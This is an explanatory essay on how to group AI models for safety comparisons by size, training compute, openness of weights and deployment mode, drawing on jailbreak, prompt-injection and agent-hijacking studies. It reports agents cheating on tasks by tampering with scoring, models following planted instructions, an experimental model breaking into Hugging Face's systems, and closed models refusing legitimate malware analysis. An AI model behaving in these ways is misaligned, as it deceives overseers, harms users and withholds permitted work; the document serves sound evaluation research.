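The older evidence on size is mixed. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a standard test of resistance to attacks, covered model families with 7 to 70 billion parameters. According to Pal's summary, it found no link between size and robustness within a family, and Mazeika and colleagues argued that training data and procedures mattered more.

Some later results go the other way. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2026) covered 63 small models. According to Pal, it found that a model with 1.6 billion parameters was about four times easier to attack with direct requests than a 12-billion-parameter model in the same family. But Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that, in a set of models derived from DeepSeek's, one type of attack worked more often as size increased, from about 33% of attempts at 1.5 billion parameters to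 55% at 32 billion.

Size may matter most among very small models, which may fail to recognise a disguised request as harmful. This could reconcile the findings, since HarmBench's smallest models had about 7 billion parameters, while half of Pal's had fewer than 4 billion. The type of attack matters too. Pal used fixed, published prompts, and size may offer less protection against an attack optimised for a particular model.

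An aviation study supports HarmBench's result for medium and large models. *Prompt Injection in Aviation NOTAM Assessment* (Brooker, 2026) tested language models on the official notices that warn pilots of hazards such as closed runways. Some notices contained planted text meant to make the model report something false. Part of the study compares seven open-weight models by size.

| Model | Size as listed | Attack success rate |
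|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 63.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 17 billion | 61.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20 billion | 57.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 52.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 59.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 63.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion | 56.7% |

The rates show no trend with size, and their 95% confidence intervals all overlap. The most informative comparisons are between related models, where Llama 3.3 70B did no better than Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-120b did no better than gpt-oss-20b.

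Brooker is right to claim only that the comparison points in this direction. The models didn't take a matching test without planted text, so some of the failures may be ordinary mistakes. The two gpt-oss models could also write answers up to four times as long as the others. With about 140 prompts per model, the margin of error on the difference between two models is roughly 12 points, so a modest effect of size could easily have gone unnoticed. A fall as large as the 39 points between Pal's two larger Qwen models would have been noticeable.

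The two studies also measure different things. Pal's models had to refuse a harmful request from the user, which developers train them to do. Brooker's models had to ignore false information in a document they were reading for an honest user. Larger models may be better at the first task without being better at the second, so an evaluator who finds that size predicts one kind of safety can't assume it predicts another.

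### Why size can work within a family and fail across families

Models in the same family usually share most of their training data, their developer's rules about what to refuse, and the methods used to teach those rules. Size is one of the main remaining differences, so any effect it has is easier to see. A larger model can learn finer distinctions, such as the one between a chemistry student's question and the same question from someone who has just described a plan to poison a neighbour.

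Across families, those other things vary too. One developer may have spent months on safety training and another a few days, and some may have filtered dangerous material out of their training data while others didn't. If these differences have larger effects than size, sorting models by size won't put them in order of safety. Pal's three small models and the four AILuminate grades for models with 7 to 9 billion parameters are examples.

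Even within a family, comparing models by size requires the developer to have applied the same safety training to each one. GPT-4o mini beat GPT-4 Turbo on HELM Safety's adversarial requests, and it was cheaper and presumably smaller, but also newer. Among current models, when Brooker planted text that imitated the style of a genuine notice, Claude Opus 5.5 passed on the false content as if it were real in 6% of cases, and Claude Haiku 5.5 did so in 16%. Anthropic sells Opus as the more capable model, but doesn't publish the size of either.

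Because of that secrecy, evaluators can't group most closed-weight models by parameter count, so a size group will usually contain only open-weight models, whatever the evaluator intended. A developer's model could then look safe compared with open-weight models of similar size, even though its customers might otherwise buy one of several closed-weight products that are much safer.

Parameter count is most useful when size limits which models can be chosen. A hospital that has to run a model on its own servers can only consider models that fit, so it makes sense to compare those. It should test each one in the form it will use, because a safety score from the uncompressed model may not apply to a 4-bit version.

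### Total or active parameters

The total and active parameter counts differ in a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a small routing component that chooses a few of them for each token. Mixtral-8x7B has 47 billion parameters in total but uses about 13 billion per token. A dense model, such as Llama-3.1-70B, uses all of its parameters for every token.

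Whether a model is flagged can depend on whether its size is measured by total or active parameters. The rule from the earlier example flags a model whose rate is more than 1.5 times its peers' median. Here, Mixtral's peers are the other models in Pal's study within a factor of two of its size. By total parameters, these are Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, whose median adversarial rate is 15.0%. Mixtral's rate of 41.0% is 2.7 times that, so the rule flags it. By active parameters, the only peer is Qwen2.5-7B at 51.2%, and Mixtral's rate is 0.8 times that, well below the threshold.

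Pal notes that Mixtral's result no longer looks odd when one counts active parameters, because it falls between the 7B and 70B dense models. DeepSeek-V3 fits less well, since DeepSeek gives its active parameters as 37 billion, about half as many as Qwen2.5-72B, yet the two had almost the same attack success rate. Neither total nor active parameter count puts all of Pal's models in order of safety. Some research suggests that refusals in mixture-of-experts models can depend on just a few experts, which might explain some of the irregularities, but Pal's data can't show whether it does.

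AILuminate's reference also depends on whether size means total or active parameters. Phi 3.5 MoE, a mixture-of-experts model from Microsoft, has about 42 billion total parameters and 6.6 billion active ones. It got a Very Good in English, as did Gemma 2 9B. If both had counted as small, one of them would have been the reference and would have gotten a Good, as the reference always does. MLCommons must therefore have left Phi 3.5 MoE out of the small models, most likely because it counted total parameters.

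Counting active parameters would have made the scale much stricter. Both models have violation rates at most half that of the current reference, so using either as the reference would at least double every system's ratio. Any system with a current ratio between 0.75 and 1.5 would fall from Good to Fair or Poor.

Published lists sometimes mix total and active parameter counts. In Brooker's comparison, the 17 billion listed for Llama 4 Scout are its active parameters, and Meta gives the total as 109 billion. The figures for the two gpt-oss models are totals, and OpenAI gives their active parameters as 3.6 billion for gpt-oss-20b and 5.1 billion for gpt-oss-120b. By active parameters, gpt-oss-120b is smaller than the 8B Llama model at the top of the table. Correcting the list doesn't reveal a trend, since both gpt-oss models are near the middle of the range by either count. In another study,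 a mix-up like this could easily create or hide a trend.

The right parameter count depends on what limits the user. In a mixture-of-experts model, all the experts have to be in memory, so total parameters determine which machines can run it. Active parameters largely determine the speed and cost of each answer. An evaluator should say which count defines the group, and give both for any mixture-of-experts model.

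### Training compute and the law

Training compute is arguably a better measure of how powerful a model is than parameter count, because it reflects the amount of training data as well as the size of the model. A small model trained on an enormous amount of text can outperform a larger one trained on little. Lawmakers have also preferred training compute. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which includes operations used to generate synthetic training data and to fine-tune the model, as well as the main training run.

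California set its threshold ten times higher. SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, counting later fine-tuning. Its heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's legislature also used 10<sup>26</sup> in the RAISE Act, which it passed in June 2025.

Outsiders can estimate a model's training compute if they know its size and how many tokens it learned from. The usual formula is:

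training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is roughly the number of operations that training requires per active parameter for each token. Processing the token takes one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations. The table applies the formula to the developers' published token counts.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute |
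|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 9 billion | 8 trillion | 4.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

Llama 3.1 405B is above the European threshold and below the Californian one. DeepSeek-V3 has the most total parameters of any model in the table, but training it took less than a tenth as much compute as training Llama 3.1 405B, mostly because it uses so few of its parameters at a time. The two models would therefore be in the same group if the four were grouped by total parameters, but not if they were grouped by compute.

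If a developer doesn't publish these numbers, outsiders can try to estimate the hardware it used, then calculate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their maximum speed, and the share of that speed that training typically achieves. Meta reports that training the 405B model took about 31 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, which can each do just under 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. If the chips achieved 40% of that speed, the total is about 4.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, reasonably close to the 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> from the formula.

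Estimates for closed-weight models are much rougher, because outsiders have to guess most of the inputs. If an analyst's figures for the number of chips, the training time and the share of the chips' peak speed achieved could each be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, the result could be wrong by a factor of more than 3. An estimate of 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would then be compatible with anything from about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup>, below the EU's threshold, to about 7 × 10<sup>25</sup>, well above it. A peer group that depends on such estimates should have wide limits, and the evaluator should check whether the verdict changes when borderline models are added or removed.

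### Why compute is a loose guide to ability and risk

A model can gain abilities from another model's training. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", which usually works better than training the student on ordinary text alone. Google trained Gemma 2 9B this way, and the 4.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations in the table cover only the student's training. Gemma still got a better AILuminate grade than Llama 3.1 405B, which used almost 90 times as much compute. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed tried to account for the teacher's training by also covering models distilled from a frontier model, if the computing cost more than $5 million. The state has since amended the act to bring it closer to California's law.

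Better algorithms let developers do more with the same compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. If that continued, an ability that took 10<sup>25</sup> operations in one year would take an eighth as many two years later, and a model with that ability could be far below the EU's threshold. Two models with equal compute are therefore good peers only if their developers trained them at about the same time.

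Developers can also improve a model's performance by using more compute to run it. Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. A model with 37 billion active parameters needs about 74 billion operations per token, so a 500-token answer takes about 4 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations, and 50,000 tokens of reasoning take 100 times as many. The longer reasoning may let the model solve problems it otherwise couldn't, including dangerous ones, without changing its training compute. According to the recitals of the EU's code, as given on Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, providers should take into account the computing resources available when people use the model.

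This affects safety tests as well. Pal left the two Gemini models on their default setting, in which they reason before answering, while most of the other models in the study answered directly. An evaluator who groups models by training compute should at least give them all the same allowance for reasoning, or report each model's allowance.

These three problems weaken the link between compute and ability, though compute still gives some idea of how much harm a model could do. It gives hardly any idea of how often a model refuses harmful requests, because teaching a model to refuse typically takes only a small part of its training. A developer could skip that step and end up with a much more dangerous model that used almost the same training compute.

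### Where compute is still useful

The best argument for grouping models by training compute is that developers know the amount before anyone has tested the model. They can plan for a legal threshold before training begins, and regulators can ask for information while there is still time to prepare. Abilities can't be tested until there is a model, and the results depend on how hard the testers try to elicit them.

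Compute is also fairly hard to game. A developer can train a model to do badly on a particular safety or ability test, but it can't easily train a frontier model without paying for chips and electricity, and those purchases leave records. Distillation is the main way around this. A compute threshold also spares small developers from expensive assessments that their models almost certainly don't need. These are all reasons to use compute to decide which models to examine first. A regulator who does this can correct mistakes later, when test results arrive.

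Even for that purpose, a fixed threshold goes out of date. The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting of the EU code's Safety and Security chapter warned of this when the code appeared in July 2025, in a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces. They say they wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers. The 10<sup>25</sup> threshold may have suited that purpose when it covered only a handful of models, but they cite estimates that it would cover hundreds within a few years. The AI Act defines systemic risk mainly by abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and most of those hundreds wouldn't have such abilities.

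The chairs suggest four remedies to the European Commission: raise or otherwise update the threshold, give providers a fast and reliable way to contest the presumption of systemic risk, explore thresholds based on other factors such as capability, and announce that enforcement will focus on risks specific to the frontier. The first is the simplest, but the Commission would have to repeat it every few years, and each increase would also exempt efficient models that are more dangerous than their compute suggests. A capability threshold avoids this problem but requires more testing. It would be sensible to combine the two, using compute to decide which models must be tested and the test results to decide which providers have further obligations.

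A threshold like the EU's is too broad for choosing peers. Models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP include Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, and this year's most advanced models. A new model with weak safeguards could look unremarkable in that group because several older models are just as easy to misuse, although they could do much less harm.

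## Grouping by openness of weights

Size and training compute are weak predictors of a model's safeguards. Openness is more closely related to safeguards because it determines who controls them after release. But open-weight and closed-weight models also tend to differ in developer, country, budget and age, and these differences may explain more of a safety gap between the two groups than openness does.

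### What openness changes

Anyone who downloads a model can modify it, including by removing the refusals that the developer trained into it. According to *Guardrails Under Test*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, refusals can probably be removed from every open-weight model. Users of a closed-weight model have to find prompts that get past its safeguards, and the provider can watch for such attempts and block the people who make them.

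The provider of a closed-weight model can also fix a serious flaw for all customers at once or take the model offline. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version, but can't recall the copies people already have. A test on release day doesn't measure this difference. A closed-weight model and an open-weight model could both fail on 5% of prompts that day, and a month later the closed-weight model might be fixed while existing copies of the open-weight model still fail on the same prompts.

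This permanence lets evaluators repeat a test on exactly the same open-weight model years later. Old scores for a closed-weight model can become unreliable, because its provider can change the model's filters without telling anyone.

A model can also change groups. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the British and American government bodies that test AI models. The model belonged in the closed-weight group until its weights were out. Publishing the weights would make the model easier to misuse but wouldn't change its answers, so its test scores would stay the same.

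### What else differs between the groups

Many leading open-weight models come from China, while the best-known closed-weight ones come from the United States. Hall reports in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that seven of the ten most popular models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers many companies' models, were Chinese and open-weight. Comparing open with closed models therefore often means comparing Chinese with American developers too.

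Developers' budgets also differ. Z.ai, the Beijing company that makes the open-weight model GLM-5.2, had revenue of $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). That is a small fraction of OpenAI's revenue, and a company with less money can probably afford less safety testing.

Models in the open-weight group also tend to be older, because providers retire old closed-weight models but nobody can retire an open-weight one. Unless the evaluator limits the release dates, the open-weight group will include more models from a time when developers put less work into safety training.

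Even models of the same age may not be well matched. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the best closed-weight models at hacking tasks. Closed-weight models from the same month are therefore likely to be more capable, which gives their developers more reason to add strong filters.

Closed-weight models also differ a lot from one another. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably bypassing the safeguards of four of them. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, but those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be bypassed for less than $300. An open-weight model could therefore look safe or risky depending on which two of these models an evaluator compared it with.

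### Two verdicts on GLM-5.2

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, three weeks after the model's release. It compared the model with other Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, and with closed-weight models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It tested the closed-weight models with their public filters on and the open-weight models without added filters.

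One set of tests measured agent hijacking, in which a model working for an honest user follows instructions that an attacker has planted. The models worked in a simulated office with emails, calendar entries and documents. CAISI picked the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks for each model, and none of them succeeded against GLM-5.2. It then used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model, and counted how many the system had to try.

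Another test used a private set of sensitive biology questions. CAISI measured how often each model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct.

| Test | GLM-5.2 against other Chinese open-weight models | GLM-5.2 against American closed-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored hijacking attacks | Safer: appeared to withstand more attempts | Riskier: appeared to withstand fewer attempts |
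| Sensitive biology questions | Safer: answered a smaller share | Riskier: answered a much larger share |

In both rows, the verdict reverses between the two columns, although the model and the test stay the same. CAISI fairly calls the model's overall performance on safeguards and security "mixed", but quoting only one column could make GLM-5.2 sound unusually good or unusually bad.

The hijacking result is tentative because the tailored attacks covered only one malicious task and one way of planting it, with five runs per model. In its summary, CAISI writes that GLM-5.2 "appears potentially more robust" than the other Chinese open-weight models it evaluated, but in its section on agent security, it calls GLM-5.2 "probably more robust" against hijacking than other open-weight models, without limiting this to Chinese models. A buyer considering a particular open-weight model should check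 whether CAISI tested it.

The results on cyberattacks depended more on the kind of request. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals). But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved developing working exploits for software flaws without an openly malicious purpose. Ten tasks aren't many, but a model that refused a quarter of such tasks would have only about a 6% chance of refusing none of the ten.

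UK AISI and CAISI found later that month that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting this kind of work either. GLM-5.2 would look normal on this measure if it were compared only with Kimi K3.

### Why prompt tests give a lower bound

CAISI warns that its safeguard results are "a lower bound" on how easily people can misuse an open-weight model, because its tests measure only misuse through prompts. Someone who runs the model on their own machine can also remove its refusals. The table uses invented violation rates to show how much this could matter, and assumes that a model without safeguards answers every malicious request.

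| Model (invented) | Violation rate in the test | Real rate if 10% of malicious requests go to copies without safeguards | Real rate if 50% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-weight | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Open-weight, careful developer | 5% | 14.5% | 52.5% |
| Open-weight, careless developer | 30% | 37% | 65% |

In the test, the careless developer's model is six times as bad as the careful developer's. If half of malicious requests go to copies without safeguards, the careless developer's model is only 1.2 times as bad. The careful developer's model is then more than ten times as bad as the closed-weight model with the same test score. Test scores are therefore more useful for comparing open-weight models when the concern is ordinary users, who seldom modify anything, than when it is determined attackers.

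The closed-weight model's real rate could also be higher than 5%. In its second update, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time with ten attempts. But these attackers have to keep finding prompts that work, whereas someone who has removed a model's refusals doesn't.

### DeepSeek and gpt-oss

CAISI's earlier, September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek compared its models with four American ones, only one of which was open-weight. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the four were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and the open-weight gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, responded to 94% of openly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents that ran on R1-0528 were also 12 times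 as likely to follow an attacker's instructions.

If gpt-oss were the only peer, the gap would no longer reflect a difference in openness. NIST's announcement gives no separate figure for gpt-oss, but if the 8% is a simple average of all four models, gpt-oss responded to at most 32% of the requests, a rate it could reach only if the other three responded to none. DeepSeek's 94% would still be almost three times as high.

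The gap is probably larger than that. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives 5% to 12% for the American models, which would make DeepSeek's rate at least 7.8 times that of gpt-oss. This range may be approximate, since the article's range for DeepSeek, 95% to 100%, doesn't quite match NIST's 94%. It is also unclear whether the test included gpt-oss. If it did, openness can't explain most of the gap, because a large gap remains between two open-weight models.

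The hijacking comparison is harder to adjust because NIST describes those peers as "frontier" models, a label that may exclude gpt-oss. If gpt-oss was one of four equally weighted models in the average, R1-0528 would still be at least three times as likely as gpt-oss to follow the attacker.

The evaluation can't show whether the difference comes from the country, the company or something else, because it included only one American open-weight model and no Chinese closed-weight model. Even so, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in NIST's announcement that the results show why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI was more careful, and MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* quotes its caveat that including a model in the evaluation is not a claim that it is better than any other.

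The comparison was better suited to the narrower decision of whether to ban DeepSeek from government devices. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quotes a member of Congress who hoped the findings would build support for such a ban. Officials who lost access to DeepSeek would most likely switch to an American product, so American products are the right peers for this decision, whether or not their weights are open.

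### A test of 72 models

A larger study, *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026), makes it possible to look at openness, size and release date together. It tested 72 models as controllers of a robot in a simulated hospital room. Each model received 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring an emergency alarm or giving one patient another's medication. GPT-5.4 judged whether each response broke the American Medical Association's ethical principles.

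The median violation rate was 23.7% for the 26 closed-weight models and 72.8% for the 46 open-weight ones. The closed-weight models weren't just refusing everything, since across all 72 models there was no significant correlation between the violation rate and how often a model refused harmless instructions. The averages for the main families were:

| Family | Developer | Weights | Average violation rate |
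|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Anthropic | Closed | 13.5% |
| Gemini | Google | Closed | 28.0% |
| GPT | OpenAI | Closed | 36.9% |
| Qwen | Alibaba | Open | 63.4% |
| Gemma | Google | Open | 64.4% |
| Llama | Meta | Open | 80.7% |

Google's two families offer the most useful comparison because they share a developer and a country. Gemma's average was still 36 points higher than Gemini's, which suggests that the gap between open and closed models isn't only a difference between Chinese and American developers. Llama's last place suggests the same. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of openness, though, because Gemma models are small enough to run on modest hardware and Gemini models are probably much larger.

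The choice of open-weight models widened the gap somewhat. Seventeen of the 46 were Llama models, all from 2024. The open-weight models averaged about 69%, but the 29 outside the Llama family averaged about 62%.

Fourteen of the open-weight models were medical versions of general models that were also in the study. Their violation rates averaged 3.4 points lower than the originals', but only half of them improved, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Open weights make such adaptations possible, and a popular model may have dozens. If an evaluator treats each one as a separate peer, one company's model can in effect be counted several times in the median.

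Newer models were safer in both groups, and larger open-weight models were safer than smaller ones. Nakao and Takemoto couldn't check the effect of size among closed-weight models because developers don't publish the sizes of those models. In a regression on 45 open-weight models, a one-standard-deviation increase in size was associated with a violation rate 10.5 points lower, and the same increase in release date was associated with a rate 13.0 points lower. For an open-weight model one standard deviation above average on both, the regression predicts a rate of about 46%, which is nearly twice the closed-weight median. Closed-weight models also had lower rates than open-weight ones across the whole range of release dates.

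The regression found no difference between open-weight families after accounting for size and date. This is limited evidence against the idea that differences in how developers train their models make size a poor guide across families, because the regression covered only four families. Nakao and Takemoto call the result suggestive. Size alone was also a weak predictor, with a rank correlation of −0.36, compared with −0.46 for release date.

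The exception among the closed-weight models was a January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose violation rate of 93.3% was about as bad as those of the worst open-weight models. An evaluator who groups models by openness should therefore at least limit the group to models of a similar age.

### The tracker of December 2026

Newer results show that the difference is easy to overstate. On 2 December 2026, *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported on Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a new public record of safety tests, under a headline that described open models as "faring worst". Gray Swan tests AI models and also sells private evaluations to their developers. The tracker has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models, labelled by whether their weights are open. Not every model has been tested on every benchmark. The two on chemical and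 biological misuse cover 54 models each, and the one on reward hacking covers 20.

Reward hacking is cheating on a task, for instance by tampering with the program that scores it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives results from the tracker's 25-scenario test, which included four open-weight models.

| Models | Weights | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
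|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | Closed | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Four open-weight models | Open | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | Closed | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Closed | 62.8% |

The open-weight models did much worse than the leading closed-weight ones, but the two worst models were both closed-weight. The best open-weight model also cheated slightly less often than Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which Gray Swan lists at 18.6%, though with only 25 scenarios, a difference of two points could easily be chance.

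The headline fits some of the other results better. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an American open-weight model, was the easiest of 24 models to break in a public contest that Gray Swan ran in November. Participants succeeded in 11.4% of their attempts against it, compared with 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra. Nemotron also did badly at resisting planted instructions. Faisal reports that attackers succeeded 94.3% of the time when given 15 attempts. But Nemotron is only one model, and Google's and xAI's results on cheating show how much models can differ within the closed-weight group.

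### The case for comparing open models with closed ones

One side of the dispute holds that evaluators should compare open-weight models with closed-weight ones because users choose between them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* makes this kind of comparison, describing GLM-5.2 as close to the leading American models in ability but far behind them in safety. If a customer can get similar work from either, the difference in safety is a reason to choose the safer one.

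There is good evidence that some users do switch. On OpenRouter, customers can choose open-weight or closed-weight models, and the open-weight ones are among the most popular. Hall also describes how Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, investigated a break-in to its systems by an experimental OpenAI model. It first tried commercial American models, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so it used a Chinese open-weight model. Strong safeguards can therefore push honest users towards models with weaker ones, and an evaluator who never compares the two groups would miss this.

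OpenRouter's ranking exaggerates how freely people switch, though. It counts tokens rather than people, so a few companies running agents all day could outweigh many ordinary users. Some users also have no closed-weight option, so it doesn't help them to know that a closed-weight model is safer. Examples are the hospital that can't let patient letters leave its servers and a researcher who studies how attacks work. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Hall that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get special access to closed-weight models than those who study defence.

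### The case for comparing like with like

Others argue that evaluators should compare open-weight models with each other, because their developers can't add filters to copies that other people run. On this view, comparing GLM-5.2 with a filtered American service penalises Z.ai for something it can't change. Such a comparison also gives an open-weight developer little credit for improving, because its model might remain the riskier one whatever the developer did.

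Grouping models by openness of weights is a reasonable way to judge a developer's effort. Developers control the refusals they train into a model before release, and open-weight models differ widely in how well those refusals work. Compared with its Chinese peers, GLM-5.2 does better by answering fewer sensitive biology questions, but that improvement is barely visible when the model is compared with closed-weight models.

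But the developer also chose to publish the weights, knowing that it couldn't enforce any filters afterwards. A comparison with other open-weight models leaves out the consequences of that choice, so it can't show that the release was acceptable. It can also set a very low standard. The earlier rule flags a model at more than 1.5 times its peers' median. In the hospital robot results, the open-weight median is 72.8%, so the limit would be 109%, and even a model that followed every harmful instruction would pass. Against the closed-weight models, the limit would be about 36%, and a typical open-weight model would be flagged.

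Although the developer can't add filters after release, the organisation that runs the model can. Avijit Ghosh, who leads technical AI policy research at Hugging Face, told Hall that "safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model". How much this helps depends on what the organisation adds. When Nakao and Takemoto added a prompt reminding the 17 models with violation rates above 80% to behave responsibly, the average rate fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%. With the reminder, one small medical model refused 96.3% of harmless instructions, up from 7.0%, which would make it useless in a hospital.

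Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that restricting American developers is unlikely to keep capable models from malicious actors elsewhere. He also questions leaving the most powerful systems to a few companies. These objections concern how governments should respond to an unfavourable safety verdict. Open-weight models may be worth having despite weaker safeguards, but evaluators can still report that the safeguards are weaker.

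An evaluator can often satisfy both sides by publishing two comparisons, as CAISI did for GLM-5.2, and saying who should use each. A bank that could buy either kind of model needs the comparison with closed-weight models. The hospital needs the comparison with open-weight models and the violation rates themselves, because the safest model it can run may still be too dangerous to use.

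## Grouping by deployment mode

The safety gap between open-weight and closed-weight models comes partly from how evaluators run them. When CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with American models, the American models had their public filters on and GLM-5.2 had none. Leaderboards often don't show such differences. A row that gives only a model's name may refer to a model run without filters on the evaluator's own computers, a model reached through a provider's interface with filters that outsiders can't see, or a model with filters that the evaluator added. The same weights can rank differently in each of these setups.

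A model's listed name sometimes includes its deployment mode. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* lists "Claude Fable 5 (with fallback)", which uses two models. Fable 5 has classifiers, small programs that flag requests about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Fable 5 can either refuse a flagged request or pass it to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, depending on the settings. A safety score listed under "Claude Fable 5" could therefore describe either setup.

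### The layers between prompt and response

A prompt can pass through several layers before the user sees a response, and most tests cover only some of them.

| Layer | What happens there | Which tests measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | A classifier reads the prompt and may block it or send it to another model | Tests through an interface or product that has such a filter |
| System prompt | The model reads standing instructions from the provider or customer before the user's prompt | Any test that uses one |
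| Model | The model answers or refuses, depending on its training | All tests, except on prompts that the input filter stops |
| Tools | An agent acts, for instance by running code or sending an email | Agent tests |
| Output filter | A second check blocks harmful answers | Tests through an interface or product that has such a filter |
| Account monitoring | The provider looks for patterns of misuse and bans users | Very few, since most tests don't last long enough for a ban |

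A test of bare weights measures the model and any system prompt the evaluator supplies, while a test through an interface usually gives one combined result for the model and the filters.

Suppose that, when tested as bare weights, model A gives harmful answers to 20% of prompts and model B to 10%. A's provider then adds an input filter that stops half of the prompts A would have answered harmfully, and an output filter that stops half of the remaining harmful answers. A's rate of harmful answers falls to 5%, so A is riskier than B as bare weights but safer as a product. If each filter stops only a fifth of what reaches it that would lead to or contain a harmful answer, A's rate is 12.8% and B is still safer. Filters that stop only a fifth may be more realistic than they seem, because the prompts a filter catches most easily are often ones the model would have refused anyway.

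With agents, it also matters whether the evaluator looks at the model's words or its actions. Arena, a company that ranks AI models, published its first agent safety results on 3 December 2026. It gave 15 open-weight models 735 dangerous requests, five times each, in an isolated test environment with no internet access. The Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技 (2026) reports in *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* that in 29.5% of cases the model refused only after taking an action. An evaluator who read only the final reply would count these cases as safe, and a filter on that reply would act too late.

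Arena ran all 15 models in the same kind of sandbox. The best, Inkling 2 Small, complied in 3.6% of runs, and the worst, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, complied in 44.2%. Differences in deployment mode are unlikely to explain this gap. Arena plans to test closed-weight models in the same way. Requests to those models will still go through the providers' interfaces, even if the sandbox is the same, so the new results won't be fully comparable with the old ones.

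### The same weights in two forms

The clearest evidence comes from pairs of results in which only the deployment mode changes. In AILuminate, MLCommons labels each system it tests as a standalone model, an API (a provider's interface, including any filters behind it), an API with options set as the developer instructs, or a "recipe" (a model and safeguards combined according to the developer's instructions). Two models, Mistral Large and Ministral 8B, provide such pairs because each appears both as an API and as a recipe with output moderation.

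Mistral Large and Ministral 8B both got a Fair through the API without moderation and a Good with it. The unmoderated versions ranked below every other system except OLMo 7B, while the moderated versions got the same grade as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. For this pair, the grade varied with moderation but not with size, even though Mistral Large has about 15 times as many parameters as Ministral 8B.

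It's harder to say how many harmful answers the moderation stopped, because each grade covers a wide range of violation rates. Moderation could have removed up to five sixths of the violations, if it took a model from just under 3 times the reference's rate to just over 0.5 times. It could also have removed almost none, if the model was already close to the boundary between the two grades.

MLCommons builds its reference from two small models, and how those models were deployed may also affect the relative grades. One of them is probably either Llama 3.1 8B, which ran in a compressed 8-bit form, or Phi 3.5 Mini, which ran through an API. If Phi is one of the two and its API had a filter, the relative grades may depend partly on a safeguard that people who download Phi don't get.

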